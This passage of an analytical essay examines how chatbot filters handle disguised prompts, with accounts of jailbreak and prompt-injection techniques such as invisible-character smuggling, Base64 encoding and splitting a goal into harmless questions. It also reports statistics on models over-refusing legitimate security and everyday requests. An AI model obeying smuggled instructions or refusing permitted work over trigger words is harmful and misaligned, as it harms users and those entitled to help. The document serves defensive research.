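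Comparing meanings doesn't solve this problem either. If an attack is written like ordinary office mail, the sentences closest to it in meaning will mostly be real office mail. A distance threshold large enough to catch the attack's paraphrases may also catch a colleague's request for the minutes of a meeting.

Chatbot users can leave things unsaid too. Someone might write, "The router in our new office still has the last tenant's login. Where would you start?" Most readers would understand this as a question about getting past the login, although it contains neither "bypass" nor any synonym for it. They would also probably think it legitimate, since the writer seems to have taken over the office. Readers infer both from what they know about offices and routers. If an operator added (have, login) to the list to catch this question, the list would also block harmless messages that mention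 having a login.

A second kind of request spreads the intent over several messages. *CoSafe* (2024) is a set of test conversations of this kind. For each one, GPT-4 starts from a single question, invents two earlier exchanges that might have led up to it, and rewrites the question so that a word such as "it" or "that" replaces something already mentioned. The last message is then unclear without the earlier ones, and a filter that checks each message alone finds only the pronoun in place of the term it stands for.

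Replacing the pronoun with what it refers to at least partly fixes this case, because every part of the request is still in the conversation. The synthetic conversations may make this look easier than it is, since GPT-4 was instructed to write coherent and fluent dialogue. Real users change the subject and come back to it, and some refer to things they never named. A filter that checks whole conversations will also raise more false alarms, as it does with any long text.

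The hardest kind divides a goal into questions that are each harmless alone. Someone planning to break into a particular building could ask about types of lock, then about how alarm sensors work, and later about when security firms usually change shifts. Students, novelists and homeowners ask the same questions. Each message is complete, with no pronoun to resolve or missing noun to restore. The disallowed goal appears only when the questions are combined, and the user may never state it.

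An operator could try listing combinations, but 200 harmless topics make 1,313,400 possible sets of three, and someone would have to decide which are suspicious. A locksmith's apprentice would match many of the suspicious sets during the first week of training. A person who asked the three questions in separate conversations, or from separate accounts, would match none unless the operator kept and combined the records.

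## Disguised text and the attempt to undo it

A user can also keep the listed words but disguise how they are written, which is called obfuscation. Spammers did this by typing a zero for the letter "o", and chatbot users can disguise words much more heavily.

### What the filter compares and what the model recovers

A computer stores each character as a number. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same but have different numbers, so a list entry for "paypal" won't match the word if one "a" is Cyrillic. A language model can often still work out which word the user meant, because it has learned from text that includes misspelled, foreign and encoded words.

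Some models can even recover text that people can't see. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes an ordinary-looking email in which invisible characters spell out an instruction to delete the reader's inbox. If the reader asks an assistant to summarize the email, the model may follow the instruction. But a disguise that is too heavy also stops the model from understanding the text, as it did in some of Hong and colleagues' experiments.

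The main types of disguise are look-alike characters, invisible characters, misspellings, altered spacing, encodings and other languages. An encoding rewrites text by a fixed rule. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists Base64, hexadecimal, ROT13 and Morse code, and notes that users can also ask the model to encode its answer. A keyword list applied to the output will then miss the answer too.

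Honest text can take all these forms. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes safeguards for AI agents, pairs disguised requests with harmless text of the same form:

| Disguise | Harmless text of the same form |
|---|---|
| Base64 | A request to decode a greeting |
| Codes from web addresses | A question about why a space becomes %20 |
| Stray characters inside words | The order number A7B3D |
| Chinese in Latin letters | Pronunciation practice |
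| Altered spacing | A question about restaurants with no spaces between the words |
| Mixed languages | A request in Spanish and English for help with debugging |

An operator who blocks every unusual form will block these as well. The alternative is normalisation, which rewrites text into a standard form so that the filter can match its words.

The filter has to normalise text before checking it. *CWE-180*, an entry in MITRE's catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a program meant to allow access only to files in an approved folder. The program checks the start of a file's path before resolving it, so a path that starts in the folder and then leads out of it passes the check. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second decoding can produce something unchecked. A chatbot's operator can't fully follow that advice, since the model may decode whatever the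 filter left encoded.

### Repairing the characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, often has several ways to encode the same text, such as storing "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent. The first step in a normalisation chain converts such variants to a single form. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2025) defines four forms. NFC and NFD merge only variants that should look and behave the same. NFKC and NFKD also replace full-width letters, joined letters and superscripts with plain characters, which undoes more disguises. The Consortium warns against applying NFKC and NFKD blindly, because they can change a text's meaning. For example, NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, and "2¼ cups" into "21⁄4 cups".

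*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that also strips accents. This recovers English words disguised with added accents, but it turns the Spanish word "año" ("year") into "ano" ("anus"), which might well be on a profanity list.

The second step removes invisible characters, which would otherwise split a listed word in two, but some languages need these characters. In an example from the Unicode Consortium's standard on security mechanisms, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible character inside it and "names" without it. Removing invisible characters also spoils the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka", and AWS notes that it may turn some flag emojis, such as England's, into plain black flags. A filter can limit the damage by keeping invisible characters where a language requires them. The Consortium has rules for this, though it wrote them for identifiers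 such as usernames.

One round of removal may not be enough, because Java stores some invisible characters as two halves, and removing one character can join two stray halves into a new invisible character. AWS therefore repeats the removal until the text stops changing, then passes the cleaned text to the model. If the filter checked a cleaned copy but the model received the original, the model would still see the hidden instruction.

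None of this changes the Cyrillic "а" in "paypal", because Unicode treats it as a separate letter. The third step uses a table of look-alikes. The Consortium's table covers about 6,565 characters, according to *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo. To compare two strings, a program replaces each character with its standard look-alike and checks whether the results are the same. For example, the digit 1 becomes the letter "l", and "m" becomes "rn". The operator has to convert the list's entries the same way, or an entry containing "m" will never match.

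This mapping garbles ordinary Russian. For example, "сор", the word for litter, becomes "cop" when its letters are converted to Latin. The filter could map only words that mix alphabets, which would leave ordinary Russian unchanged, but the Consortium points out that someone can write a look-alike of "scope" entirely in Cyrillic. The Consortium intends the converted text only for comparison, so the model should receive the text without this conversion.

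The order of the steps affects the result, because NFKC and the look-alike table disagree on 31 characters, including the long "s" of old printed books. NFKC turns "ſail" into "sail", while the table turns it into "fail". In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo describes a project that maps look-alikes before converting to lower case, because lower-casing first loses information. For example, a capital "I" looks like a small "l", but a small "i" doesn't. To reduce false positives, the project also leaves out the change from "m" to "rn".

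*Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, tests this kind of repair. Look-alike characters changed the classifier's verdict on 5.5% of 520 prompts, and undoing the substitutions before classification reduced this to zero. The researchers call the test a partly closed loop because their program reversed changes they had made themselves. The test shows that the repair works on known substitutions, but an attacker can look for characters missing from the table.

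### Spelling and spacing

The fourth step allows for misspellings. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which tests robots that follow written commands, describes a spelling corrector that replaces a word with the nearest one in its vocabulary if that word is close enough and clearly nearer than any other. It turns "staove" into "stove". The corrector runs after Unicode standardisation. It should also run after look-alike mapping, because each swapped letter left in place counts as a spelling mistake, and a word with three of them may be too far from the original to correct.

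A small vocabulary can be enough for a robot, but people mention surnames, medicines and brands to chatbots, and a spelling corrector may change these into ordinary words. Allowing for misspellings when matching words against the blocklist is even riskier, because real words can differ by one letter. An entry for "bomb" would then also match "comb" and "tomb".

Attackers also use digits as letters and put spaces inside words. A filter that converts digits back to letters, reading 7 as "t" and 3 as "e", turns the order number A7B3D into "atbed". *Baszta*'s program avoids some of this damage by leaving numbers, web addresses and email addresses alone. A filter that deletes every space to catch spaced-out words will find "bomb" in "club ombudsman".

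### Decoding and translating

The fifth step looks for encodings and decodes them. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of AI agents that make payments, reports that its scanner could detect text disguised with look-alikes, invisible characters and full-width letters. The scanner missed instructions in Base64 and in the percent-encoding used in web addresses, and the researchers recommend decoding both before the scan. They didn't test text with several layers of encoding, but they suggest decoding it until it stops changing and scanning it again after each round.

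The decoder can't use the output of the previous two steps. Base64 treats "1", "l" and "L" as three different characters, so mapping look-alikes, lower-casing or correcting the spelling corrupts the message. The filter has to keep a copy of the text from before those steps and decode that. The decoded text then needs to go through all the steps from the beginning, since it may contain look-alikes of its own.

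*Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection* (Shavit, 2026) describes RLM-JB, a system that decodes text before applying keyword rules. It decodes only Base64. The input must be long enough and contain enough characters from the Base64 alphabet. That alphabet includes every English letter, so a good deal of ordinary prose may pass this test, but the system also requires the decoding to succeed. It then splits long text into segments, and a language model judges each one. If any segment is judged malicious, the verdict for the whole text is "malicious".

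Three rules can then change the verdict:

1. If the verdict is "safe" but the text contains signs of indirect weapon instructions, it becomes "malicious".
2. If the verdict is "malicious" but the text has signs of reporting and none of weapon instructions, it becomes "safe".
3. If the input was in Base64 and the verdict is still "safe", it becomes "malicious" when the decoded text contains jailbreak keywords or is hard to read.

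Without decoding, the keywords in the third rule would have nothing to match. But that rule would also flag someone who pasted a Base64-encoded picture, because pictures don't decode to readable text. The second rule is riskier because it lets surface features override the model's decision. An attacker who knew those features could add them to any jailbreak unrelated to weapons.

Shavit's paper is also unclear about how RLM-JB handles a Base64 passage inside an ordinary message. The main text describes finding encoded passages and keeping both the original and decoded versions, but the procedure in the appendix decodes the whole input and analyses only the result.

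With GPT-5.2 as the judge, RLM-JB caught 98% of 400 attacks and flagged 2% of 200 harmless prompts written by a language model. GPT-5.2 alone, the baseline, caught about 60% of the attacks. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the keyword rules, because RLM-JB also decodes and splits the text, and Shavit reports no version without the rules. The attacks were modelled on AutoDAN, which writes fluent prompts, so few of them may have needed decoding. Shavit also reports a false positive rate of 1.67% for the baseline and says that every alarm it raised was correct, which can't both be true.

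The last step is translation. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a detector that translates prompts from more than 100 languages into English before checking them. An English list can then match a request in Polish if the translation contains a listed word. Translation can also create false matches. The Spanish sentence "La bomba no funciona" can mean that a pump isn't working, but "bomba" also means "bomb", and a translation made without context may use the wrong meaning.

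Translation should come near the end because translators work better on correctly spelled text. But the filter has to identify the language before it corrects the spelling, or an English dictionary will "correct" Spanish words. Sentra-Guard cuts text to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), so its detector can miss a request in the part of a long prompt that is cut.

### Flagging text that splits into short tokens

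A filter can also look for signs of disguise without undoing it. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose doing this by counting tokens. A tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens for a model, builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging sequences that often occur together. Common words therefore become single tokens, while encoded text breaks into many short ones. The filter calculates

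characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags the prompt if the result is below a threshold. In one example, 613 characters of a speech by Martin Luther King make 128 tokens with GPT-4o's tokenizer, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher that shifts every letter three places, they make 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for that tokenizer is 2.92.

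Zychlinski and Kainan took nearly 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and disguised each in five ways: the letter-shifting cipher, Base64, binary, reversed text and digits in place of letters. The method correctly classified 99.7% to 99.9% of the roughly 120,000 prompts, depending on the tokenizer.

They don't report a false positive rate, but their results limit how high it could be. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter was 99.6% accurate on equal numbers of ordinary and Base64 prompts. Even if every error was a false alarm, the filter wrongly flagged only about 0.8% of the ordinary prompts. By the same reasoning, it missed at most about 0.8% of the Base64 prompts. Reversed text was the hardest to detect, but the filter missed at most about 1.2% of it.

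They appear to have chosen the thresholds using the same prompts they tested. That probably made little difference, since each tokenizer has only one threshold and there were many prompts. The two largest datasets are a bigger concern because they consist of prompts about science exhibits and the video game *Dota 2*, while chatbot users also paste in web addresses, part numbers and code, which can split into short tokens too.

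The method works poorly on Chinese and Arabic, whose ordinary text also has few characters per token. Zychlinski and Kainan suggest first identifying Chinese and Arabic text with GPT-2's tokenizer, because it usually uses more than one token per character in those languages. They don't examine disguised text in either language.

A prompt that mixes plain and encoded text is another weak case, because the plain part raises the average. Zychlinski and Kainan propose checking a few tokens at a time and show an example with a window of five, but they give no error rates for this version. A 500-token prompt contains 496 such windows, and a part number in any of them could cause a false alarm. Small changes, such as altering one letter of a listed word, are also hard to detect because they prevent an exact match but barely change the average for a long prompt.

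The token count also can't distinguish an encoded attack from an encoded greeting, so it would be more useful for choosing which prompts to decode than which to block.

### Nine patterns and a curly apostrophe

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested a keyword filter in front of two working models. Its nine regular expressions looked for role-play personas, attempts to override instructions and signs of encoding. Each model received the same 20 attack prompts, half of them disguised and half role-play:

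| Model | Successes without the filter | Successes with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

The filter blocked none of 10 harmless prompts, but with so few, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 31% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval).

The improvement is only three prompts on one model and four on the other. Niloy and Rahaman ran each prompt once, with settings that let the models' answers vary, so some of the difference could be chance. The combined totals also don't show whether the patterns helped against disguised text or only against role-play. A second filter, which scored prompts on special characters, signs of encoding and mixed alphabets, didn't lower either model's total.

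The scoring is a more serious problem. Niloy and Rahaman counted an answer as a success if it was at least 50 characters long and contained no phrase from a list of refusals. The list used only straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals written with curly ones. In their main test, on seven models, at least 80 of the 472 counted successes were refusals of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B produced 49 of them, nearly half of its 102 counted successes.

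Some of that model's nine successes without the filter may therefore have been refusals too. If the filter blocked a prompt that the model had already refused in a reply containing a curly apostrophe, the attack success rate fell even though the filter had prevented nothing. None of the 80 came from Mistral-7B, but the scoring also counted many answers as successes when the model had failed to decode the request.

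Niloy and Rahaman used a language model to rescore the main test, but not the filter test. This lowered the measured attack success rate against Llama-3.1-8B from 40.8% to 18.4%. Across all seven models tested, the scoring model rated 62.3% of the answers to disguised prompts at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% fully harmful. These ratings haven't been validated against human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm.

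The scoring list missed refusals written with curly apostrophes because it matched exact characters, which is also why a blocklist misses a Cyrillic "а". Unicode normalisation with NFKC wouldn't have fixed this, because it leaves curly apostrophes unchanged. The processing chain in *DeBERTa-ConPara* straightens them in a separate step.

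## Legitimate requests that lists block

A filter that undoes disguises will find more of the words on its list, including those that people typed for good reasons. Suppose an intent list contains (bypass, security), and five people write to the chatbot in one morning:

| Person | Request | A helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator testing her employer's router | Can an outsider bypass the security on this model? | The router's weaknesses |
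| Student | How did the thieves bypass the museum's security? | An account of the theft |
| Translator | How do you say "They bypassed the security" in Portuguese? | One sentence |
| Novelist | Rewrite this scene so that Marta bypasses the security before dawn. | A page of fiction |
| Customer | Someone emailed me an offer to bypass the security on my phone. Where do I report it? | An address |

The parser finds the right pair in all five requests, and the filter blocks all five. The translator and the customer want answers that would be useless to a burglar, so a check that considered the whole request could let them through. The administrator wants the same answer an intruder would, and her request is legitimate only because of her job, which she can mention in a message but can't prove.

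People who quote or discuss attacks can easily outnumber attackers. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched a month of GitHub posts for text aimed at AI agents, using their own list of 3,721 attack phrases, which is comparable to the one in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by project owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 (94%) were false positives. In 53 of these, ordinary English such as "new instructions" matched by coincidence. Another 29 were vulnerability reports or security discussions that quoted attacks, and 12 were tests of programs that clean or check input. Most websites have fewer security researchers than GitHub, but coincidental matches could happen anywhere.

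Ordinary users also type attack phrases in harmless requests. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, collected 770 harmless prompts from the Singapore public service's chatbots. One user told the chatbot to ignore all the previous prompts except the first, then asked about claiming for a taxi to work. Another pasted in the opening of the DAN jailbreak and asked for help adding up some figures.

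Security staff may have the most trouble, because their work requires an attacker's vocabulary. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5% of the requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass", and 11.2% of the others. The models also refused requests that mentioned authorization more often than those that didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). When the team reworded the requests that mentioned authorization to leave it out, refusals fell to 13.7%.

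The vocabulary comparison is weaker evidence than the rewording test, because requests that mention exploits may also concern more sensitive tasks. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 5% of the requests contained the listed words. The most striking result, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a mention of authorization, therefore comes from about ten requests. The models also weren't simply matching words, since vocabulary and authorization together predicted refusals only slightly better than chance. A blocklist of the same words would have refused every request that used them.

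### Exceptions for negation and context

An operator can try to rescue honest requests by adding exceptions, such as one for negated verbs. Consider two messages:

- "I don't want to bypass the security, I just need my password reset."
- "I can't bypass the security on this router. What am I doing wrong?"

Suppose a rule exempts negated verbs. If a user says they don't want to bypass the security, the negation belongs to "want", so the rule doesn't exempt "bypass" and the filter still blocks the message. If a user says they can't bypass the security and asks for help, the negation belongs to "bypass", so the rule lets the message through. The operator could exempt "don't want to" and stop exempting "can't", but then a user could say they don't want to bypass the security by accident and ask what to avoid, and a full answer would explain how to bypass it.

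An exception for quoted text would help the translator, but anyone can put quotation marks around a request, and the model can still read it. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes a fast detector for prompt injections. It lists text that quotes or discusses attacks among the detector's remaining failures and leaves such text to later checks.

An exception for fiction is riskier. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that refuse harmless questions, suggests that refusing some requests for fiction may be worthwhile, because otherwise a model may follow malicious instructions set in a novel. Le and colleagues' detector, a language model with detailed instructions, disregards fictional and academic framing before it judges a request. It then looks for "safety signals", words such as "identify" or "protect against". It allows a question about how to identify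 phishing emails but treats "explain how phishing works" as an attack, even when a student asks. Its instructions warn against trusting a claimed purpose, but an attacker can also use words such as "identify".

An exception is safest when the exempted wording also changes what the model produces. A model that only translates a sentence about bypassing security adds no information about how to do it. To exempt the administrator's request, the operator needs information from outside the message, such as whether her employer has registered her account for security work. The operator could then apply a different list to that account without relying on what she types.

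### Three sets of harmless prompts

Researchers have built tests for this fault, mostly to examine models and trained detectors. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions, 25 in each of ten types, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Many of the safe questions differ from an unsafe one by only a few words, such as killing a Python process (stopping a program) and killing a person. A keyword list containing "kill" would block both. An intent list should distinguish them, because (kill, process) and (kill, person) are different pairs. But it does no better than a keyword list when only the context makes a question safe, since (build, weapon) also matches a question about building a weapon in Minecraft.

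With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Without that prompt, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe questions and 97.5% of the unsafe ones. Mistral's model, with no system prompt, fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but also only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model has learned to react to certain words instead of the whole sentence. The pattern of refusals fits this explanation, but the researchers couldn't check the training data to confirm it.

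By 2024 newer models could answer nearly all of XSTest's safe questions. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) generated harder ones automatically in *OR-Bench*. A model with few restrictions wrote 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each as five harmless requests that might still provoke a refusal. The team told the model to avoid fictional settings and words such as "safe" or "legal". Three other models voted on which results were harmless, leaving 80,000 prompts. A hard subset contains about 1,000 of these that at least three leading models refused, and a separate set contains 600 harmful prompts. In one example that the team expects models to answer, a store owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, which is close to the shopkeeper's question about burglars.

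On the hard subset, GPT-4o refused 6.7% of the prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43.8% and Claude 3 Opus 91%. Across 32 models, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89). Ordinary users would see far lower refusal rates, because the team selected these prompts for the hard subset because models refused them. Some of the refusals may be correct. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the 80,000 prompts that passed the vote are harmful. That is up to 1,440 prompts, more than the whole hard subset, and selecting prompts that models refuse would tend to pick them out.

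NotInject is the closest of the three to a test of blocklists. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, ranked words by frequency in prompt injections and in ordinary prompts, then calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w)

where R_b is the word's rank in ordinary prompts and R_m its rank in injections. A word that ranks 2,000th in ordinary prompts and 50th in injections scores 1,950. A language model and three people with security expertise removed unsuitable words, which left 113. Another round of generation and checking produced 339 harmless prompts, 113 each with one, two or three of the words.

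This is almost a recipe for writing a blocklist. A list of those 113 words would block all 339 prompts, so the test can't distinguish one such list from another. It does distinguish trained detectors, which could in principle learn from the rest of the sentence:

| Detector | Harmless NotInject prompts blocked | Attacks caught in other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's PromptGuard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
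| LakeraGuard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard's high block rate looks much less impressive beside the first column. To improve their own detector, InjecGuard, Li and Liu tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged revealed a bias. They then generated 1,000 harmless prompts containing the flagged tokens and retrained the detector with them. Its false positive rate on NotInject fell from 35.7% to 12.7%, while the share of attacks it caught rose slightly. A blocklist can't be corrected this way, because deleting the entry "ignore" also lets through every attack that only that entry would catch.

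Newer detectors do better on NotInject, although some still flag more prompts when there are more trigger words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the detector Granite flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's rate rose from zero to 3.54%. LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own detector, flagged none of the 339 prompts, though its true rate of false alarms could still be about 1%.

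A good score on NotInject doesn't guarantee a low false positive rate elsewhere. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports tests on harmless text that software tools return to AI agents. PIGuard (formerly InjecGuard) flagged 29.5% of these outputs in one set of tasks, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the tool outputs. The flagged outputs contained no instructions, so the problem isn't limited to trigger words. An operator needs to test a filter on the kind of text it will receive.

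Le and colleagues report precision (the share of flagged prompts that were attacks) and recall for AWS's prompt-attack detector that imply it flagged 59 of 159 attacks and 767 of 770 harmless prompts. They hand-picked the harmless prompts to include some that resemble attacks, so this result doesn't show how often the detector flags harmless prompts in ordinary traffic. The detector also flagged harmless prompts so much more often than attacks that the test should be checked for errors.

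### How many blocks are correct

The share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends on how rare disallowed requests are. If a share π of requests is disallowed, the block rate is r and the false positive rate is f, then

share of blocks that are correct = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f].

If 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are disallowed, a filter that blocks 50% of disallowed requests and 1% of legitimate ones will stop 500 disallowed requests and 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 5% of its blocks are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.05%, or one legitimate request in 2,000. A test with a few hundred harmless prompts can't confirm a rate that low.

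Overall accuracy hides the problem because disallowed requests are rare. This filter classifies 98.95% of requests correctly, but a filter that never blocked anything would score 99.9%. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) makes the same point about the LLMail-Inject contest, where fully successful attacks made up only 0.814% of submissions in the first round and 0.337% in the second. Attacks are even rarer on GitHub, where Nakibly and Babo found 43 in hidden text among 142.7 million issues, code submissions and comments. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 33,000 false alarms there for each attack. Attacks probably make up a larger share of chatbot requests, since anyone can type one into the chat.

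The result changes if a match sends the request to a second check instead of causing a refusal. Le and colleagues' figures imply that their detector, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, caught 138 of 159 attacks and flagged 30 of 770 harmless prompts. With GPT-5.1 it caught 125 and flagged 3. If those rates held for the requests that match the list, the outcome would be:

| After a match | Disallowed requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Correct blocks |
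|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 500 | 9,990 | 5% |
| Check with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 434 | 389 | 53% |
| Check with GPT-5.1 | 393 | 39 | 91% |

Only the 10,490 matching requests, about 1% of the total, go through the second check, which took about 1.5 seconds with the Gemini model and 4 with GPT-5.1. Most honest users whose requests match the list would therefore face a short delay instead of a refusal. The drawback is a lower block rate, because the second check lets through some disallowed requests that the list caught, and the 500 that the list missed never reach it.

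The rates may not carry over exactly, because requests that match a list are harder to judge than average, although Le and colleagues' harmless prompts include many such requests.

### The cost of each added synonym

Each added entry can stop more disallowed and more legitimate requests, in proportions that vary sharply. In this invented example, 1,000 requests in a million are again disallowed:

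| Entry added | Extra disallowed stopped | Extra legitimate stopped | Correct blocks for the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (bypass, security) | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| (circumvent, security) | 20 | 10 | 42% |
| (get around, security) | 50 | 250 | 33% |
| (disable, alarm) | 30 | 3,000 | 8% |

The four entries together stop 300 disallowed requests and 3,560 legitimate ones, or about 12 legitimate requests for each disallowed one. An operator who accepts that ratio might still reject the last entry, which stops 100 legitimate requests for each additional disallowed one. The operator should therefore decide how many mistaken refusals to accept for each correct one, then apply that limit to the additional requests each entry stops. The limit can be much higher if a match only triggers a second check.

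Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, measured a trade-off of this kind in an open-source detector that originally used regular expressions. Munirathinam added a component that compares a prompt with known attacks word by word and lets synonyms match. On a public set of injections, the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, rose from 0.033 to 0.378, with no additional false alarms on the set's 56 harmless prompts. If the original version produced no false alarms, recall is F1 / (2 − F1), so the share of attacks caught rose from about 2% to 23%.

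On NotInject, the synonyms raised false positives from 3 to 13 of 339 prompts (0.9% to 3.8%), a drawback that testing only on the earlier set would have missed. Munirathinam blames synonym groups that are too permissive. The synonyms also gave no protection against an attacker who knew which ones the component accepted. The component detected 19 of 20 attacks before such an attacker rewrote them, and none afterward. Munirathinam evaluated his own software, which makes these unfavorable results more credible than the favorable ones.

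### Keeping the list narrow

Defenders of lists reply that an operator can leave out doubtful synonyms, include only entries that honest people hardly ever write, and let the model's own training deal with the rest. Corll's results support the first part of this argument. A set of 75 hand-written patterns had a precision of 99.2%, or about one false alarm for every 124 attacks caught, but it caught only 14.1% of the attacks.

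Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test prompts were attacks, Corll's figures imply a false positive rate of about 0.11%. At that rate, among a million requests with 1,000 disallowed, the patterns would block 141 disallowed requests and about 1,136 legitimate ones, so only 11% of the blocks would be correct. The false positive rate may be lower in ordinary use, because the harmless prompts in a security test may resemble attacks more than ordinary requests do. Either way, a narrow list blocks far fewer legitimate requests than the 9,990 in the earlier calculation, but it misses most of the attacks.

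Narrower entries also prevent only some false alarms. A longer, more distinctive phrase is less likely to match by coincidence, but it will still match when someone reporting an attack quotes it exactly. If Nakibly and Babo had used narrower phrases that removed all 53 coincidental matches and kept all 7 correct ones, there would still have been 63 false alarms, 41 of them from people discussing attacks or testing defences. Such false alarms may be negligible for a recipe chatbot, which few people would use to report an attack, but not for a company that sells security software.

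## Trained detectors and the place left for lists

A listed phrase blocks a request by itself, whatever else the request contains. A trained detector can weigh all the words together. The simplest kind, a linear classifier, learns a weight for each word from labelled examples and adds the weights up:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ measures how prominent word i is in the prompt, wᵢ is the word's weight and b is a constant. The detector blocks the prompt if the score is above zero. A blocklist is the special case in which every listed word has a large positive weight and every other word has a weight of zero.

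Suppose training has produced these invented weights, with a constant of −1.0:

| Word | Weight |
|---|---|
| ignore | 1.1 |
| previous | 0.9 |
| instruction | 0.6 |
| washing | −1.4 |
| jumper | −0.8 |

If each word present counts as 1, "Ignore previous instructions" scores 1.1 + 0.9 + 0.6 − 1.0 = 1.6, and the detector blocks it. "Can I ignore the washing instructions on this jumper?" scores 1.1 + 0.6 − 1.4 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −1.5 and passes. The negative weights do the same job as the innocent words in Graham's spam filter. Attackers can exploit these weights by adding innocent words to a prompt.

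### A classifier trained on 30,937 prompts

Rao and colleagues dropped keyword counting from their pipeline and made a linear classifier the main filter instead. Their corpus contains 18,701 jailbreaks, 2,100 prompt injections and 10,136 harmless prompts. They trained the classifier on more than 28,000 of these, using TF-IDF to measure how prominent words and short phrases are, and tested it on the rest. It classified 93.4% of the test prompts correctly.

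The errors are less evenly spread than that figure suggests. The results table treats "benign" as the positive class, so its specificity of 96.5% is the share of attacks that the classifier blocked, and its sensitivity of 87% is the share of harmless prompts that it allowed. In their discussion, Rao and colleagues read the 96.5% the other way round, as evidence that the classifier rarely blocks harmless prompts. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

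| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,456 attacks | 1,405 | 51 |
| About 709 harmless prompts | 92 | 617 |

The classifier let through about 3.5% of attacks, a good result, but it also blocked 13% of harmless prompts. Few operators could accept that many false alarms in a product where nearly every request is legitimate.

The same confusion affects the comparison with ShieldGemma, a Google model that checks prompts against written guidelines. By Rao and colleagues' own definitions, ShieldGemma let through 95% of the attacks and 98% of the harmless prompts, yet they describe it as blocking most inputs.

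They also combined the linear classifier with a store of known attacks and two ready-made classifiers. The combination blocked 1,405 attacks, the same number as the linear classifier alone, so the extra layers apparently caught nothing new. These layers can still add false alarms, since the two ready-made classifiers blocked 5.5% of harmless prompts when tested separately. The team gives no false positive rate for the combination.

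None of the 51 attacks that passed the filters got a harmful answer, which Rao and colleagues report as an attack success rate of zero. But the model was hard to attack even without the linear classifier, when only 15 of the 719 attacks that reached it succeeded. At that rate, all 51 attacks would fail about a third of the time.

No prompt appears in both the training and test sets, but prompts made from the same template can, and that would inflate the result. The test set contains about 7% of the corpus. If the team split the corpus at random and a template had produced five prompts, the chance that a test prompt from that template had at least one of the other four in the training set would be 1 − 0.07⁴, or 99.998%. Rao and colleagues don't describe removing near copies or holding out whole families of attack.

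Le and colleagues criticize public test sets for a related reason. The attacks in them repeat old templates and the harmless prompts are often greetings or simple questions, so a detector that relies on words like "ignore" and "override" can score well. On their private set of prompts from Singapore, small trained detectors did much worse than large models with detailed instructions. Their published rates imply these counts:

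| Detector | Attacks caught (of 159) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 770) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 25 (16%) | 37 (5%) | 0.04 |
| ProtectAI | 63 (40%) | 133 (17%) | 0.04 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B version | 86 (54%) | 74 (10%) | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 117 (74%) | 15 (2%) | 0.53 |
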